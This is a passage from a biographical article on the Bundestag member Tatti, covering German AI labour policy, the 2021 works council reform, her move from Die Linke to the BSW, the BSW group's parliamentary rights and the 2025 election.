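The November debate partly supports Sitte's complaint. Kolbe called for AI that put people first and solved real problems, which she said could be a "unique selling point" and an economic opportunity. Peter Felser of the AfD warned that Europe was becoming a "digital colony" and wanted European hardware and software. Despite their very different politics, both connected European values with Europe's place in the market. But Kolbe had other reasons too. She told members that most people's worries about AI concerned their own jobs, and pointed them to the proposals on labour market research and co-determination.

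Die Linke could have approved the report and recorded its objections separately, as the AfD did. The AfD attached several opinions of its own, and Felser called the text the lowest common denominator of all the parties. Abstaining expressed more disapproval than this but less than a no vote, and it left Die Linke free to support individual recommendations, such as those on works councils.

Hoffmann, dissatisfied for another reason, wrote that none of the project groups had managed to develop concrete measures and that the commission could not agree on the SPD's idea of an inspection body for algorithms. Her first criticism is too harsh on the project group on work, which had named specific rights for works councils. However, it had not drafted legislation, and the government still had to decide which of those rights to adopt.

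Butollo later returned to the subject of international competition in *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien* (2025), arguing that aims connected with the common good were increasingly losing out in the race between technology companies and between countries.

### The works council law of 2021

The government adopted a small part of what the work group had wanted. On 21 May 2021 the Bundestag passed the Works Council Modernisation Act (*Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*), which mentioned AI in German works council law for the first time. It made three changes on the subject:

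- When a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now assumes that it needs an expert.
- Employers must inform the works council in good time when they plan to use AI in work processes, and discuss the plans with it.
- A works council's right to approve guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also applies when AI draws them up.

The first change applies, for example, when a company wants to buy software for sorting job applications. Before 2021, the works council could ask for an expert at the company's expense, but the employer could reply that the council did not need one. The council then had to prove the need in a labour court, perhaps while the company was already installing the software. Since the reform, the employer can no longer dispute the need. The two sides still have to agree on the expert and the cost, so a determined employer can use those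 negotiations to cause delay.

The law gave works councils less say over training than the group had proposed. If the employer and works council cannot agree, either can now call in a conciliation board, but the board can only mediate. The group had recommended a right of co-determination, which normally allows the board to impose a decision.

In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Betriebsräte* (2021), Kolbe and Röspel welcomed the law as a first step. Ver.di was more critical, according to slides from a conference of Gelbe Hand, a union-backed association against racism. The union had long wanted easier access to experts in general, but the law granted this only for AI. It also objected that the law lacked a binding right of co-determination throughout the process of using AI. Such a right would resemble the continuous involvement that the commission's work group had recommended in 2020.

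### Unions and AI since then

Tatti supported wider co-determination again in her second term. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Quinto, 2023), a submission to the labour committee, lists her among the signatories of a Die Linke motion on strong works councils during the "transformation" of the economy. The party tabled a motion with the same title in April 2024, after she had left. In that motion, *Zukunft, mitbestimmt*, Ferschl, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) attributed the transformation to digitalisation and climate change and warned that new technology could make work more intense.

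Die Linke also kept asking how the government itself used AI. It learned that more than 200 AI applications were in use across the federal government, according to a later party paper printed by the Bundestag. In that paper, Die Linke complained about how the government had handled the commission's many recommendations for the public sector.

AI is now common enough in German companies that the commission's figure of 6 per cent is mainly of historical interest. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue from the DGB, Germany's trade union confederation, states that the technology has arrived in the country's workplaces. Yasmin Fahimi, the DGB's chair, said that how companies introduce it often remains a problem. The DGB wants new and clearer rules, including on co-determination.

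North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, has its own AI commission, which held a hearing on work and training in September 2025. The DGB's regional branch saw great opportunities in AI for better work in its submission, *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW zur Anhörung von Sachverständigen Enquetekommission IV* (2025). In February 2026, the national DGB said that reliable studies of how AI affects employees, companies and the quality of work were still rare.

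## The move from Die Linke to the BSW

On 23 October 2023 Sahra Wagenknecht and nine other members of the Bundestag, including Tatti, announced that they were leaving Die Linke. Wagenknecht had clashed with the party's leaders for years. She wanted less immigration, opposed sanctions on Russia and arms deliveries to Ukraine, and accused the party of caring more about educated city-dwellers than about low-paid workers. In June 2023 the party executive had declared that it saw no future with her and called on her to give up her seat.

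The ten jointly explained their decision, complaining that Die Linke had neglected social justice and peace and had driven away its traditional voters by courting young urban activists. *Anti-Globalist Leftist Party Recognized—and Firewalled—in German Bundestag*, an article in the right-wing outlet The European Conservative, summed up their complaint as a "left-liberal drift".

It is unclear which of these points mattered most to Tatti. There is no obvious reason for the break in labour policy, her own field, since Die Linke had backed both of her motions on platform work. When she spoke for the new party in the Bundestag in February 2024, she promised "an honest political offer" and said citizens trusted the other parties less and less, but she did not mention a disagreement over labour policy.

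### The dispute over her seat

Die Linke wanted those who had left to give up the seats they had won on its lists. Tatti refused, as the law allowed. Under Article 38 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, members of the Bundestag represent the whole people, are not bound by orders or instructions, and answer only to their conscience. Lawyers call this the free mandate. *Gewählt ist gewählt* ("Elected is elected"), a 2023 taublog post critical of Die Linke, quotes the Bundestag's research service as noting that the law on political parties expressly lets party members leave at any time.

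The party's argument was therefore moral, and it was fairly strong in Tatti's case. She had entered parliament through the party's list, which won seats in 2021 only because of three constituency victories. All three winners stayed in Die Linke. The party would also have kept its numbers if all ten had resigned their seats, because the next candidate on the party's list normally replaces a list member who resigns.

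The free mandate exists to prevent party leaders from threatening members with the loss of their seats. If leaving a party meant leaving parliament, members who disagreed with their leaders would have to keep quiet or lose their jobs. Parties also change course between elections, and a member who leaves may be closer to what voters supported than the colleagues who stay.

Die Linke had just lost another member, Thomas Lutze, who moved to the SPD that October and kept his seat. The taublog post argued that Die Linke should make the same demand of him if it really considered keeping a seat to be theft.

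While Tatti was speaking in the Bundestag in February 2024, Maja Wallstein of the SPD called out that Tatti had no good reason not to give back her seat, according to the *Stenografischer Bericht, 152. Sitzung* (2024). Wallstein's parliamentary party had accepted Lutze a few months earlier. Maria Klein-Schmeink of the Greens shouted that the BSW members were only in the Bundestag because they had stood for Die Linke.

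### How Die Linke lost its parliamentary party

After Lutze left, Die Linke had 38 members in the Bundestag, one more than the 37 a parliamentary party needed. Ten more then left, which reduced it to 28, nine below the minimum.

The ten had left the party in October but at first stayed in its parliamentary group. Reinhardt (2023) reported in *Jedem Ende wohnt ein Anfang inne* that the group's chair, Dietmar Bartsch, called it "politically dead". Its dissolution took effect on 6 December 2023, and its roughly 100 employees lost their employer.

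All 38 members then became unattached. They could still speak and put individual questions to the government, but for about eight weeks Tatti could not table motions or minor interpellations, which much of her earlier work had relied on.

### The BSW group

According to the Bundestag (2024), the ten formed the BSW group on 12 December 2023 and applied for recognition the same day, though some accounts date its formation to 11 December. The party itself was not founded until 8 January 2024. The group elected Wagenknecht as chair, Klaus Ernst as her deputy and Tatti as parliamentary managing director (*Parlamentarische Geschäftsführerin*), according to the Wikipedia article *Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance*.

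This job is similar to a chief whip's in the British parliament. The managing director negotiates the agenda and speaking time with the other parties, decides who will speak, makes sure members turn up for important votes, and handles procedural disputes. In a large parliamentary party, several people share the work. The BSW had only ten members to cover every subject in the Bundestag, so deciding where to send them mattered more than usual.

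The group could also send one member, normally a managing director, to the Council of Elders (*Ältestenrat*). The council brings together the Bundestag's president, the vice-presidents and representatives of the parties to plan the parliamentary timetable and settle internal matters such as the use of rooms. The BSW's representative could vote on internal matters, but the parliamentary parties could agree on the timetable without the group's consent.

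The Bundestag recognised the BSW group on 2 February 2024, together with a group formed by the 28 remaining members of Die Linke. According to *Kanzler zeigt Initiative* in Das Parlament, the Bundestag's weekly newspaper, the governing coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP voted in favour, as did the BSW group, while the CDU/CSU and AfD voted against. The table compares the BSW's rights with those of a parliamentary party.

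| | Parliamentary party | BSW group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | at least 37 | 10 |
| Bills and motions | yes | yes |
| Full members on committees | yes | yes |
| Minor and major interpellations | no limit | ten a month in total |
| Roll-call votes | can demand one | only with the support of 37 members |
| Basic state funding | full amount | half |

Thorsten Frei of the CDU objected that these rights were too generous. He feared that parties would fragment further and wanted to ensure that breaking away to form a group was "not attractive". Irene Mihalic of the Greens replied that the members were already in parliament, whatever rights they received.

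The funding rules give Frei's point some support. The European Conservative put annual public funding at €4.9 million for the BSW and €7.4 million for Die Linke, or about €490,000 and €264,000 per member. Each group received half of the basic amount regardless of its size, so the smaller group received more per member.

### The limit on questions

The most contentious rule limited each group to ten interpellations a month, including minor ones and the rarer major ones, which can lead to a debate. Die Linke's parliamentary party had submitted about 40 a month before it dissolved. After the split, the same 38 members could submit only 20 between the two groups.

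In *Anerkennung und Rechtsstellung der Gruppe BSW im 20. Deutschen Bundestag*, Ernst, Tatti and Wagenknecht (2024) proposed removing the limit. They pointed to the PDS, Die Linke's predecessor, which had sat in the Bundestag as a group from 1994 without one. They also argued that the government had coped with the parliamentary party's questions before the split and had no reason to expect more work afterwards.

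Tatti defended the amendment in the debate. She welcomed the recognition itself and said the BSW's other rights largely matched those of the PDS group. But she called the limit an "unnecessary" way of restricting the opposition, and objected that the government was apparently deciding how closely the opposition could check it. She also criticised the CDU/CSU, the largest opposition party, for not defending a right that every opposition needs. The BSW reserved the option of going to court.

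The coalition made several arguments for the limit:

- Katja Mast of the SPD called it a middle way between a parliamentary party and unattached members. Each member could also still submit four written questions a month and two oral ones per sitting week.
- Mihalic pointed out that one interpellation could contain any number of questions, so the groups could combine several subjects in one text.
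- She also argued that the earlier groups had entered the Bundestag as groups, while this parliamentary party had dissolved itself, and that the number of interpellations had risen sharply since then.
- Torsten Herbst of the FDP compared the groups with the CDU/CSU, which was five times as large as both together and submitted about 300 minor interpellations a year. The two groups could submit 240.

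Herbst's comparison shows that the limit was generous for the groups' size. But small opposition parties rely on written questions more than large ones do, because they get little speaking time. Combining questions, as Mihalic advised, would have kept most of the information available. It would also have weakened her argument about the workload, since ministries would have had to answer just as many questions in fewer documents.

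Her point about self-dissolution is weaker against the 28 members who stayed than against Tatti and the other nine, who had caused the loss of status by leaving. The limit applied to both groups. In a parallel amendment printed by the Bundestag, Die Linke argued that the limit violated its members' constitutional right to take the initiative in parliament.

The Bundestag rejected both amendments. Later that year, however, Das Parlament reported that the two groups could again submit unlimited interpellations until the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled. The newspaper also interviewed Tatti as managing director about how group status affected her work and what the BSW planned for the next election.

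Figures in the Bundestag's *Anfragen*, its official count of questions to the government, suggest that lifting the limit mattered much less to the BSW than to Die Linke. The BSW group submitted 63 minor interpellations and one major one before the term ended in March 2025, or fewer than five a month. Die Linke's group submitted 366 in all, about 27 a month. Tatti's group may have reached the limit of ten in a busy month, but over the whole period it used less than half of what the original rule allowed.

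### Building the party in Baden-Württemberg

Tatti co-founded the BSW's state branch in Baden-Württemberg and organised the party there. The party records of the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin) list her as state chair. This work differed from running the group in Berlin because a new party needs local organisers and candidates before it can fight an election.

The BSW first stood for election across Baden-Württemberg in the European election of June 2024. It won 230,856 votes there, or 4.5 per cent, according to the state returning officer (Landeswahlleiterin Baden-Württemberg, 2024). Its national share was 6.2 per cent, so the party found it harder to win votes in the south-west, as Die Linke had.

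Few members of Die Linke in Baden-Württemberg seem to have followed her. The state party's *Rechenschaftsbericht Landesvorstand 2023 2025*, a report by its executive, describes the losses to the BSW as limited. The executive had an interest in playing them down, but it also reported that membership later rose to more than 10,000, with much of the growth during the 2025 election campaign.

### The 2025 election

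Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the Bundestag election took place on 23 February 2025 instead of the following September. Tatti headed the BSW's list in Baden-Württemberg, so she was almost certain to win a seat if the party cleared five per cent nationally. That still looked likely in late December, when one polling institute, INSA, put the BSW at 8 per cent, according to Bitschnau's (2025) article on why the party failed.

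The BSW won 4.98 per cent nationally, missing the threshold by roughly 9,500 votes, and so won no seats. Its share in Baden-Württemberg was lower, at about 4 per cent. On election night Tatti nevertheless called the result "fulminant", roughly "brilliant". It was a respectable share for a party just over a year old. The shortfall was so small that missing or wrongly recorded votes became an issue after the count.

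The exception that had saved Tatti's seat in 2021 still applied, but the BSW had won no constituencies. A year earlier she had told the Bundestag that her colleagues did not intend to remain a group for long and would return as a strong parliamentary party. Instead, Die Linke returned with 64 seats, including six in Baden-Württemberg, where it took 6.8 per cent of the vote.

Under Article 39 of the Basic Law, Tatti remained a member until the new Bundestag met on 25 March. The old Bundestag held a special session on 18 March to consider changes to the constitution, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2025), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, confirmed that the outgoing parliament still had full constitutional legitimacy. Tatti and the other nine BSW members could therefore vote on changes that would bind later governments.

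### Since leaving the Bundestag

Tatti has held no documented public office since then, and her personal website was offline by July 2025. The BSW stood in Baden-Württemberg's state election in March 2026, according to a ballot notice from the municipality of Pfaffenhofen. There is no record of Tatti having a leading role in that campaign.
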